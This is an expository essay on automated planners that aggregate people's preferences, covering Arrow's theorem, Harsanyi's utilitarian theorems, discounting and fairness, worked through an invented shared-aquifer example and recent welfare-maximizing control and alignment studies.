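# Automated planners that aggregate people's preferences over long-term and systemic effects, and the grounds for trusting them

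## What a preference-aggregating planner is, and the choices it cannot avoid

A preference-aggregating planner is an automated system that collects many people's preferences, predicts the long-term effects of each available decision, and picks the decision that does best by some rule for combining those preferences. The idea draws on social choice theory and control engineering. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on elections in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Control engineering is the design of systems that measure a process and keep correcting it, as a thermostat does.

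Narrower systems of this kind are already in use. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes among its field's successes the rules that share out internet capacity, schedule traffic in mobile-phone base stations and allot slots to aircraft. It also describes a social planner with authority over a whole system, which repeatedly makes decisions from live measurements, under uncertainty, and aims to maximize long-run welfare. Writers on AI ethics have considered much larger planners, up to a superintelligent system that would manage the world on humanity's behalf.

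At any scale the planner needs five parts:

- a set of people with standing, meaning those whose preferences it counts;
- a measure of their preferences, such as votes, survey answers or records of what they buy and do;
- a model of consequences, which predicts what each decision would bring about;
- an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice;
- a horizon, which is how far into the future it counts consequences.

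The operator is the company, agency or person that builds the planner, runs it and can alter it. The operator has to settle all five parts before the planner can decide anything.

The model of consequences is useful because it captures effects that people miss when they look at one decision by itself. A delayed effect arrives long after the decision that causes it. A systemic effect arises from many people's actions together and isn't visible in any one of them. One example is the energy use of self-driving cars, which Seth Baum (2020) discusses in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. A car can drive fast, which suits its occupants, or economically, which suits nearly everyone else. Mersky and Samaras, whose tests Baum cites, found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. That difference is trivial on one trip but adds up to an enormous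 amount of energy across the world's fleet.

### Ten farms and one aquifer

A small invented example shows both kinds of effect. Ten farms pump irrigation water from a shared aquifer that stores 100 units and gains 10 units a year from rain. Each farm can pump one or two units a year. The first unit is worth 10 to the farm and the second is worth 3. These values are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers an outcome. If the stored water runs out, each farm can still pump one unit a year from the rain, but that unit is worth only 5, say, because it comes late in the season and from the bottom of the well.

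If all ten farms hold back and pump one unit, they take out 10 units a year, the rain puts 10 back, and each farm gets 10 a year for good. If all ten pump two units, they take out 20, the store falls by 10 a year, and after ten years it is empty. Each farm then has had 13 a year for ten years and gets 5 a year from there on. The running totals for one farm look like this:

| Years counted | All pump two units | All pump one unit |
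|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 50 |
| 10 | 130 | 100 |
| 16 | 160 | 160 |
| 30 | 230 | 300 |

The two totals are equal when 130 + 5(*T* − 10) = 10*T*, which gives *T* = 16, so restraint wins only over horizons longer than 16 years. A planner could instead count every future year but give later years less weight, multiplying a benefit by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. Pumping is then worth (13 − 8*d*¹⁰)/(1 − *d*) in total and restraint is worth 10/(1 − *d*), so restraint wins when *d*¹⁰ exceeds 3/8, which means *d* is above about 0.907. Economists usually express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit must grow to make up for a year's delay. Restraint wins here if that rate is below about 10.3%.

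If nine of the farms pump two units every year, the tenth can extend the life of the store from ten years to about eleven by holding back. But after eleven years it will have earned 110, instead of the 135 it would have earned by pumping two units, and it will never make up the difference. If the other nine hold back, the tenth can pump two units every year and lower the store by only one unit a year. The water then lasts a century, during which the farm earns 13 a year instead of 10. Whatever the others do, the farm gains by pumping two units, unless the farmer gives full weight to years 80 or more ahead and at most one neighbour overpumps.

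So for any horizon from 16 to 80 years, every farmer would be better off if all ten held back, but each still does better by pumping. When everyone is pumping two units, a farm that skips its second unit for one year gives up 3. The saved water delays the dry date by a tenth of a year, which is worth only 0.8 to that farm, so it keeps pumping. A planner for the whole valley would count the benefit to all ten farms, which is 8, and would skip the unit.

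A farmer in this story who looks more than 16 years ahead wants to pump two units this year, but also wants a future in which everybody in the valley pumps one. Neither preference is a mistake, and the second doesn't require generosity. The first is about the farmer's own action, given what others do, and the second is about what the whole system produces. A planner that learns from pumping records and then gives people more of what they chose will drain the aquifer while satisfying every preference it has measured. Asking people about the whole system doesn't guarantee restraint either, because a tenant whose lease ends in twelve years does better if everybody pumps two (140 against 120) and will sincerely say so.

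*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the paper by Arrow that founded the modern theory, draws a related distinction between a person's tastes, which rank states of society by the person's own consumption, and the person's values, which add general standards such as fairness. Arrow observed that markets take account only of tastes, so the pleasure someone takes in a neighbour's well-kept lawn has no direct effect on what the market produces. The farmers have only tastes, yet their two preferences still conflict. If some of them also care about the wetland downstream, the planner must also decide whether that concern should count. Arrow thought no formal test could settle this, because dislike of factory smoke on one's own land and dislike of other people's religion in a distant country have the same mathematical form, and counting one but not the other is itself a value judgement.

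### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum separated three decisions that designers of such systems tend to treat as one: who has standing, how to measure what those people value, and how to aggregate the measurements. He was responding to proposals that an AI take its ethics from society instead of from its programmers, which appeal partly because they seem to spare programmers from choosing. Baum argued that programmers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the three decisions determine how it would do so. A process can revisit its own rules, but its initial rules govern how it does that. His example is women's suffrage, which came about in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

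In the valley, each of the three decisions can determine what happens to the water. For example, if only the ten farmers have standing and most hold short leases, the planner pumps. If the people who will farm there in forty years also have standing, the planner almost certainly holds back. Baum expects a system that gives standing only to the living to give future people little consideration, because people generally value later events less than present ones.

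The way a planner measures preferences can also change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save fuel, and either behaviour could be defended as reflecting her true view. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system might track on a person's behalf: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if informed and rational, the person's interests, and moral values. These differ in ordinary cases, and Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are an especially poor guide where people have got used to having little and so ask for little. The aquifer case depends on how much people discount the future, which is hard to measure at all. Baum cites a review by Frederick and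 colleagues of 41 studies, whose estimates of people's yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Some of the spread arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement. The rate at which the valley's decision changes, 10.3%, lies inside that range, so an operator could change the result by choosing one respectable method over another.

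Many systems aggregate preferences without anyone having chosen a rule for it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay adjusted itself to whoever talked to it, which in effect let people vote as often as they liked, and a small group of persistent users taught it to be obscene. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find that affected people have conflicting preferences at every stage of making an AI system, from the choice of training data to the choice of what to optimise, and that developers usually combine these preferences implicitly or leave them out. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise write that alignment work often combines different people's values implicitly or indirectly.

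Seth Baum is right that an operator cannot abstain from ethics. His suggestion that the choice between asking society and building in a fixed ethical view may matter less than the choice of who counts is less convincing. Even after the operator has decided who counts, how to measure their preferences and how to combine them, the decision about the valley still depends on what its people want, whereas a planner with a built-in ethic would give the same answer whatever they wanted. Baum allows for this when he grants that asking people reduces how far designers impose their own views.

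### Arrow's theorem

The ten farms are identical, so any sensible rule for combining their preferences gives the same result. Real groups disagree, and then the rule matters. Suppose three farmers must choose among an equal cap of one unit each, tradable quotas that let a farm buy its neighbour's water, and free pumping. They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
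|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 | Cap | Quotas | Free pumping |
| Farmer 2 | Quotas | Free pumping | Cap |
| Farmer 3 | Free pumping | Cap | Quotas |

Farmers 1 and 3 prefer the cap to quotas, farmers 1 and 2 prefer quotas to free pumping, and farmers 2 and 3 prefer free pumping to the cap. Each farmer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so two of the three farmers would rather have a different option whichever one the group picks. If a planner compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the last option to enter always wins, so the operator who sets the order of comparison chooses the policy.

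Condorcet knew of such cycles. What Arrow proved is that the trouble does not lie with majority voting in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard list of five conditions on a rule that works from people's rankings:

- it gives a result whatever rankings people turn out to have;
- the result is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
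- if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of any third.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every group, but many groups have preferences that never produce a cycle, so it doesn't imply that every group decision is arbitrary. An operator therefore has to drop at least one condition or give the planner more information than rankings.

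One way out is to rely on people's preferences being orderly enough. If the only question is how much each farm may pump, every farmer has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never cycles, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. This works when everyone cares about the same single feature of the options. Cap, quotas and free pumping differ in who gets the water as well as in how much the valley uses, so the farmers can rank them in ways that Black's result does not cover. The operator cannot get the farmers to judge the options by the same feature by choosing a rule, though there is some evidence that discussion can move people towards doing so.

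Asking for less than a full ranking helps little. Suppose a group that prefers A to B and B to C must still prefer A to C, but its ties need not carry over in the same way. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions then gives power to a fixed set of people, who get their way when they all agree and each of whom can block the rest.

The condition that critics attack most is the last one, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow defended it on the ground that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not available. But it also shuts out preferences that anyone can observe: to rank Gore against Bush in the American election of 2000, a rule must ignore where voters put Nader, who was on the same ballot. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces the condition to the influence on economics of logical positivism, the doctrine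 that only verifiable claims have meaning, and thinks that it did the study of welfare great harm. Without the condition an operator can use, for instance, the Borda count, which awards points by place in each person's ranking. (For the three farmers it yields a three-way tie.)

A planner that drops independence can be manipulated. Under the Borda count, people can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever they think of that rival. The count is therefore not strategyproof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Hall and colleagues show the same weakness in a natural way of putting everyone on a common scale, which is to divide each person's costs by the range those costs cover. In their example, two options tie under this method, but changing only the costs of a third option makes one of the two win. Whoever controls the list of options can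 thereby control the choice. Someone might also manipulate people's preferences before they reach the planner, a danger that Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, thinks earlier writers overlooked.

The remaining way out is to give the planner more information, either by having people grade each option or by using utilities. It matters exactly what the utilities contain. Knowing how strongly each farmer feels, on that farmer's own private scale, is not enough, and Arrow's impossibility survives it. If nobody can say how one farmer's unit of utility relates to another's, then multiplying one farmer's numbers by a hundred changes nothing real, yet it would let that farmer swamp any sum. The planner needs interpersonal comparisons, judgements that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. Amartya Sen showed that acceptable rules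 appear once the planner can make some of them, and Hall and colleagues turn this into a design procedure in which the comparisons that the operator can defend go most of the way to fixing the rule. They apply it to a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity its customers' solar panels produce, so that somebody has to be cut back:

| What the planner can compare across people | The rule that follows | Result on the grid |
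|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Do the best for the worst-off person | Equal cuts for all |
| The size of gains and losses | Add up utilities, with weights if some people have special claims | Smallest total cut |
| Nothing, though everyone has a known worst case | Multiply people's gains over that worst case | Nobody cut off entirely |
| Both who is worse off and the size of gains and losses | Take the average and adjust it for inequality | A compromise between total and equality |

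The first row also needs a requirement of fairness towards the worse off, and the third relaxes independence so that the worst case can serve as a benchmark. John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum in the second row differently, from conditions on rational choice under risk.

Arrow would have objected to most of this table. He assumed that utility cannot be measured in any sense that matters for welfare, and his theorem shows what follows from that assumption. Some values are also hard to add up because, as Seth Baum points out, their holders refuse to trade them at any rate. If one person would absolutely forbid heavy pollution and another would absolutely forbid limits on how people drive, a planner that accepted both values as stated would have to weigh infinity against infinity. It could cap the strength of every preference, but that would misrepresent the people who hold such values.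 An operator who adds up utilities therefore takes a position on how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, and has to be able to defend it.

### Four views

There are four main views on whether and how anyone should build such a planner. The first is that utilities can be compared between people, and the planner should maximise a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's utilities into one score for each outcome. The second is that the planner should serve idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly, because their current preferences may rest on ignorance or habit. The third, held by Gabriel among others, is that people with lasting disagreements about value can still agree on a fair way to decide what an AI system should pursue, and that the system's authority has to come from that agreement. The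 fourth is that no single planner should be in charge of the aquifer, let alone a society.

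## The case for a planner that maximises welfare

A planner that maximises welfare scores each decision with a social welfare function and picks the one with the highest score. With any sensible function, it never picks a decision when another would leave everybody better off. Rules that sound fairer can pick such a decision. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one plan and 3 each under another. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so a planner that minimises inequality picks the second, although both people are worse off under it.

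That test gives no guidance when some people gain and others lose, which is the usual case. Most defenders of this view say the planner should then add up everyone's utilities. Adding suits systemic effects because the total includes harms too small for any one person to notice. The planner for the ten farms could use it to justify a loss of 3 to one farm by a gain of 8 to the valley. Defenders still need a reason to add utilities instead of combining them in some other way. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, the doctrine that right action maximises total well-being, but took it for granted that well-being should be added up. They credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding.

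### Harsanyi's two arguments

By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding utilities because they doubted that anyone could measure or compare them. Abram Bergson had proposed that people choose a social welfare function in any form that suited their ethical judgements. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that people cannot freely choose the form once decisions involve risk.

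His theorem is about lotteries, meaning plans whose outcome is uncertain, and it has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The planner ranks lotteries in the same way, by the expected value of its own score.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

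Utility here has the meaning John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it, based on choices between gambles. Say a farmer rates no water at 0 and a full allotment at 10. If she is indifferent between a half allotment for certain and a 70% chance of a full one, the half allotment has a utility of 7.

The theorem's conclusion is that the planner's score must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference:

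*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

A small example shows why the planner adds up utilities. A new well can serve either Ann's farm or Ben's. Serving Ann's is worth 10 to her and nothing to Ben, and serving Ben's is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. A third plan pipes some water to both farms and is worth 5 to each of them. Tossing a coin for the well also gives each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and the pipe. By the third premise, the planner must be indifferent too. By the second premise, the toss scores exactly halfway between giving the well to Ann and giving it to Ben. The pipe must therefore have the same score, with no extra credit for equality.

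The same reasoning works in general. The planner has to treat two lotteries alike whenever they give everyone the same expected utilities, so its score can depend only on the list of those utilities. Call this score *f*, and let *a* and *b* be two such lists. A lottery that yields *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise gives people the list *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the second premise then requires

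*f*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) = *p f*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) *f*(*b*).

A function that satisfies this for every *a*, *b* and *p* must be a constant plus the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Pareto indifference alone even allows them to be zero or negative. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with a stronger premise, under which the planner must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes every weight positive but doesn't fix their sizes, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If an operator multiplies Ann's utilities by 100 and divides her weight by 100, the planner makes the same decisions. An instruction to weight everyone equally therefore has no meaning until somebody specifies how much of Ben's utility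 one unit of Ann's is worth.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that people can compare utility between individuals, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest difference in happiness that a person can notice counts the same for everyone, it provides a common unit. But using this unit would give more weight to people who notice finer differences, which isn't obviously right.

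Harsanyi's other argument deals with the weights directly. An impartial observer ranks states of society without knowing which person he will be, with an equal chance of being each one. If he ranks lotteries by expected utility, he ranks these states by the average of everybody's utilities, which gives each person the same weight. Harsanyi took this to be the moral point of view. The observer still has to compare people by judging whether it is better to be Ann, with her tastes and half a well, or Ben, with his tastes and a whole one. John Rawls later imagined people choosing from behind a similar veil of ignorance, and concluded that they would protect whoever turned out worst off. Greaves notes that Harsanyi relied on standard decision theory, while Rawls relied on a highly non-standard one.

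A rival device removes chance by having the planner imagine living every life in turn, as William MacAskill invites readers to do at the start of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The planner is then certain to live through any wretched life, rather than facing a small chance of it, so its attitude to risk no longer matters. The two devices can give the same ranking for a fixed group of people. If the number of people can change, Harsanyi's observer cares about average welfare, while someone who expects to live every life has reason to care about the total.

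Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that none of this amounts to utilitarianism. Utilities derived from gambles measure how people choose under risk, which may differ from how well their lives go. Perhaps a half allotment does the farmer exactly half as much good as a full one, and she rates it at 7 instead of 5 only because she is cautious. A planner that adds up such numbers would be adding up a mixture of well-being and caution. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" could refer to any of several scales, so there was no other exact quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. If she is right, the dispute is about words, but the operator still has a practical problem. A planner that learns utilities from gambles lets people's attitudes to risk affect how much water they get.

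### What each kind of comparison permits

The right way to combine utilities depends on what the operator can compare. Suppose two farms, Upland and Lowland, will share the water from a new reservoir under one of three plans. The numbers are each farm's gain in utility over getting no water.

| Plan | Upland | Lowland | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | **22** | 2 | 40 |
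| B | 12 | 5 | 17 | 5 | **60** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | **6** | 36 |

A planner that adds up utilities chooses A, one that puts the worst-off first chooses C, and one that multiplies the gains, a rule economists call the Nash product after John Nash's work on bargaining, chooses B. To decide between the rules, the operator can change the numbers in ways consistent with its information and see whether each rule's choice changes.

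If the operator knows, on a common scale, how much more each farm gains from one plan than from another, but not how well off either farm is to begin with, the operator can't rule out that Lowland's numbers should all be 20 higher. If they were, A would still have the highest total, by the same margin. The choice under the worst-off rule would change from C to A, so it depended on information the operator didn't have.

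If the operator knows who is worse off but not by how much, it could replace every number in the table with its logarithm, which keeps them in the same order. The worst-off rule still selects C, but B now has the highest sum.

If we can't compare gains between the two farms, Lowland's unit might be ten times too large, in which case its gains should be 20, 50 and 60. The sum rule then selects C and the worst-off rule selects A, the reverse of before. The product rule still selects B, because every product rises tenfold. It depends on the ratios between a farm's gains, and Lowland gains two and a half times as much from B as from A whatever the unit.

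The product needs a benchmark, which here is getting no water. Without one, an operator who can't compare people's welfare faces Arrow's impossibility again. Hall and colleagues recall that the only rules that respect unanimity and independence, and don't let tiny errors in the data reverse a clear ranking, are dictatorships, in which the planner follows one fixed person. No rule meets these conditions and also treats people alike.

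Choosing the benchmark is a moral decision too, because maximising the product favours people with good fallbacks. If Upland already has a spring worth 7, plan C is ruled out because it leaves Upland worse off than its fallback. Upland's gains over the fallback are 13 under A and 5 under B, so the products are 26 and 25. The planner therefore switches from B to A, and Upland gets more water because its spring means it needs the water less.

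### From formulas to working systems

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, mostly at Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to build a welfare-maximising planner for a whole economy, though a toy one. Four simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses, while a planner set their tax rates and shared out the revenue. The workers and the planner all learned by trial and error. The planner was scored on productivity multiplied by equality, and its taxes scored 16% higher than the best standard alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people recruited online played a version of the game, the planner's taxes balanced productivity and equality about as well as the Saez formula did.

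The score builds in a judgement about whose income matters. The team measured equality as one minus a rescaled Gini index. With four workers, productivity times equality is a weighted sum of their wealth, with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from poorest to richest, so an extra coin for the richest worker added nothing to the score. In a later paper (2022), the team reported that the planner recovered the textbook optimal tax in a simple economy and beat the alternatives in more complex ones, although workers learned to game the tax system. *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers with language models that played personas drawn from American census data. In all this work, the researchers had written or prompted the people's utilities, so the planner had access to them.

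Hall and colleagues start from the harder situation in which the operator doesn't know how much each household loses from a unit of unused electricity. In their solar-power case, the choice of rule depends on what the operator knows about these losses. If every household has the same panels and the same tariff, the operator can add up the losses. If the losses differ and nobody can verify them, the operator should use the Nash product, with a complete cut-off as the benchmark. If the operator can tell only which household suffers most, it should protect that household.

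The procedure ends with a published statement of the comparison and the reason for it, such as that the operator adds up losses with equal weights because all the rooftop installations are identical. This is the approach's best feature, because it turns part of an ethical choice into a factual claim that a household with different panels can dispute.

Keeping to a rule over time is harder than stating it. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, then measure the result and plan again. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries on a shared network and reduced the capacity of a line that served three of them. In the forecasts, the worst-off rule and the Nash product both spread the burden across everyone. In the simulated outcome, the worst-off rule burdened the hardest-hit household even more than adding up did, and it raised total cost by 13%, against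 4% for the Nash product. A controller can plan to leave a household short now and make it up later. In one forecast under the worst-off rule, for example, a household got no grid energy in the first few steps. If the controller replans every time before the compensation arrives, the household may never get it.

This is a serious warning for a planner that justifies today's sacrifices by later benefits. Hall and colleagues restrict their method to narrow tasks, such as distributing energy to a fixed set of houses, and don't claim to have solved the problem. They regard optimal planning for an entire society over an infinite future as intractable.

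*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI models that serve many people. Developers usually train such models by pooling people's judgements about which of two responses is better, without recording who made them. On the paper's assumptions, the trained model affects everyone's welfare, on average, exactly as if each query were answered by one of those people, picked at random. When people judge consistently, this amounts to counting votes, and each person has the same say however much they care.

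Their alternative is to estimate each person's utilities separately, as a weighted sum of features of the responses, and then maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person. They measure welfare against a model that picks between responses at random, so a floor of zero means nobody does worse than under random choice. They tested this on 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Some people fell below zero under both the pooled method and maximisation without floors. The floors prevented this, but they lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A few people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for this loss, and including them made everyone else worse off.

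A floor has the same effect as extra weight for the people it protects. In the reservoir table, a floor of 5 for each farm rules out A, and B has the larger total of the remaining two plans. Counting Lowland's gains three times also favours B, as the totals become 26, 27 and 24. Floors are one answer to Harsanyi's question about weights, but the operator still has to choose them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets the floors, and they leave open who that should be.

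Estimating utilities raises the problem of units again. These statistical models infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Unless the designer rescales the results, a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who may care just as much. The assumption that utilities are simple weighted sums seems to matter less. When the team let the features have curved effects, decisions based on the weighted sums lost at most 4% of the total welfare in any of their four datasets.

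### Coin tosses, separate lives and mistaken beliefs

In a 1967 comment, the economist Peter Diamond attacked Harsanyi's second premise, which concerns how the planner ranks lotteries. Suppose there is no pipe, so either Ann or Ben must get the whole well, and the planner is indifferent between the two. The second premise then requires it to be indifferent between giving the well to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

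Defenders of the sum can reply that losing a fair coin toss is a different outcome from losing because the planner chose Ann. If Ben minds the difference, his utilities will reflect it, and the planner will toss the coin. This saves the premise, but the planner now needs to know how people feel about its procedures. And if defenders of the sum may redescribe the outcomes in every awkward case, no case can count against the premise.

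A planner that makes the same kind of decision many times has a more practical answer, which is to take turns. Hall and colleagues consider a task that falls on two people twice. Whoever does it alone bears a cost of 10, and if they share it, each bears 8. A planner that wants to keep the largest individual cost down can apply that aim to expected costs or to actual ones, and to each round or to the running total:

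| What the planner tries to keep low | Share both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected cost, round by round | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest actual cost, round by round, on average | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest expected total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest actual total, on average | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

A planner that adds up burdens gets 32 for sharing and 20 for each of the other three policies, so it ranks those three equally. In the bottom row, tossing a coin each time does worse than the other two because it leaves an even chance that the same person does the task twice, whereas under the others each person does it once. A planner that keeps a record of past burdens can therefore provide much of the fairness that Diamond wanted without randomness. His objection still applies fully to decisions that are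 made only once, such as where to build the dam.

Rawls raised a different objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which philosophers call the separateness of persons. A farmer may sensibly accept one bad year for the sake of ten good ones, because the same farmer lives through all of them. Under plan A, Lowland does badly so that Upland can do well, and no one person experiences both the loss and the gain. The objection applies strongly to the idea of living every life in turn, which treats different people as stages of one life. It applies less to Harsanyi's theorem, which starts from each person's own preferences and never merges them, though the theorem still allows plan A.

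Defenders can add that utilities already reflect how much more the first unit of water matters than the tenth, so maximising their sum usually favours spreading the water around. In the table it doesn't, because Upland makes so much better use of the water. Floors protect people more reliably, but using them means giving up part of the theorem. If Ann and Ben each have a floor of 5, giving the well outright to either of them breaks the floor for the other, while a coin toss gives both an expected utility of 5 and is allowed. The planner then forbids both options but permits a lottery between them, a pattern that Diamond defended and Harsanyi's second premise excludes. A floor on expected utility is also weaker than it looks. Wojtowicz and colleagues average each person's welfare over many decisions, so someone can do very badly in one and still be above the floor.

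The objection that matters most for long-term planning is that people disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, showed what can go wrong when they don't, using the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Suppose each man values winning at 1, staying at home at 0 and losing at −5, and is 85% sure he will win. Each then expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, so both want the duel. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. A planner that maximises the sum of their utilities must therefore forbid the duel, whatever probability it assigns to each man winning, and so overrule a unanimous preference.

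The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. The two men agree on the duel only because their opposite desires and opposite beliefs cancel out. Mudekereza (2025) recounts in *Robust Social Planning* that Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in 1995 proved that Harsanyi's result breaks down in general once people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes.

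Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by requiring the planner to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The planner then adds up people's utilities with one set of weights and averages their beliefs with another. Greaves cites a defence of this division by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not to their empirical beliefs. The reply is convincing for the duel, since the men's beliefs can't both be right. It is less convincing when a planner overrules a whole valley based on its own forecast, because the planner's forecast may be the mistaken one.

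Mudekereza takes up that worry. In his model, each person has a set of forecasting models that they find plausible. The planner suspects that all of these may be somewhat wrong, so it also considers models outside the sets, but takes them less seriously the further away they lie. Under the unanimity condition he starts from, such a planner adds up everybody's utilities but adopts one person's beliefs and never averages them across people. One reason is that a pooled belief would be fragile, because it would change with the policy under examination. Another is that the planner regards a blend of two models as a statistical artefact, less well supported than either model. If one hydrologist thinks a layer of clay seals the aquifer and another thinks a river feeds it, the average of their forecasts gives odds that neither account supports.

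Pooling is possible again under a different unanimity condition, but only if people's tastes all differ and some of them share at least one plausible model. The original result depends on the planner's aversion to blended models, and forecasters who have seen averages beat individual experts may not share that aversion. If the original result applies, an operator who wants everyone to have a say in the planner's decisions can let them influence its values but not its forecasts, and the operator has to justify the choice of whose forecast to use.

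All these repairs require the planner to separate what people believe from what they want, but most ways of collecting preferences record only the combination. A farmer who votes for unrestricted pumping may overestimate the aquifer's depth, or may know the depth and resent being told what to do, and the planner can't tell which from the vote alone.

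## The case for a planner that serves what people would want if better informed

Suppose the farmer who votes for unrestricted pumping believes the aquifer stores 1,000 units, when it stores 100. On her figures, all ten farms can pump two units a year for a century, so over 30 years she expects 390 from pumping and 300 from restraint. In fact pumping will bring her 230, so a planner that follows her vote gives her less of what she was voting for than restraint would. On the second view, the planner should instead follow her idealised preference, which here is what she would want if she knew how much water there was.

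Delayed and systemic effects give this view much of its appeal. People learn which lunch they like because they get the result within minutes, but they can't learn that way about an aquifer that runs dry once, ten years after the decision, because ten farms pumped from it. A farmer who relies on the aquifer may have a settled aim and be wrong only about how to achieve it. Often, though, people have no settled preference to correct. For example, if an empty aquifer would make the ground sink under a village in fifty years and nobody there has thought about it, nobody has a view on how much water they would give up to prevent it. The planner can only estimate what people would want if they considered the matter, and that may depend on who explains it to them and how.

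### True, advised and laundered preferences

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but in a later essay he said the social welfare function should use their true preferences rather than the manifest preferences they show in their behaviour. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. That exclusion needs a separate defence, because a well-informed person can still be spiteful.

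Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Harsanyi among many philosophers, including Sidgwick, Hare and Rawls, who tied a person's good to informed desires. Sobel's simplest case is someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. Eating it would benefit this person even though they don't currently want it.

However, what informed people want for themselves may not suit the uninformed. A farmer who knew everything about groundwater would have no reason to attend an evening class on it, while the actual farmer might gain a lot from the class. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treated the informed person as an adviser. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". The difference matters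 for planning because an informed farmer would pump right up to the safe limit every year, knowing where it was, but would advise someone who didn't know to leave a margin.

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the idea a practical form in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He defended filtering people's preferences before counting them, whereas a bill of rights restricts the results of a collective decision regardless of what people wanted. He argued partly that people have preferences about their own preferences, and would be glad to have some of them ignored.

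David Enoch questions whether anyone who believes that people's desires determine their good has a reason to improve those desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense, he points out, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct. Enoch concludes that people who idealise desires must be assuming that a right answer already exists for the improved desires to detect. Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting, where the organisers have tasters clean their palates between samples without any idea which flavour ought to win. They only want each taster to respond to the ice cream and not to traces of toothpaste. Information does the same for desires, by making them respond to the option as it would really be.

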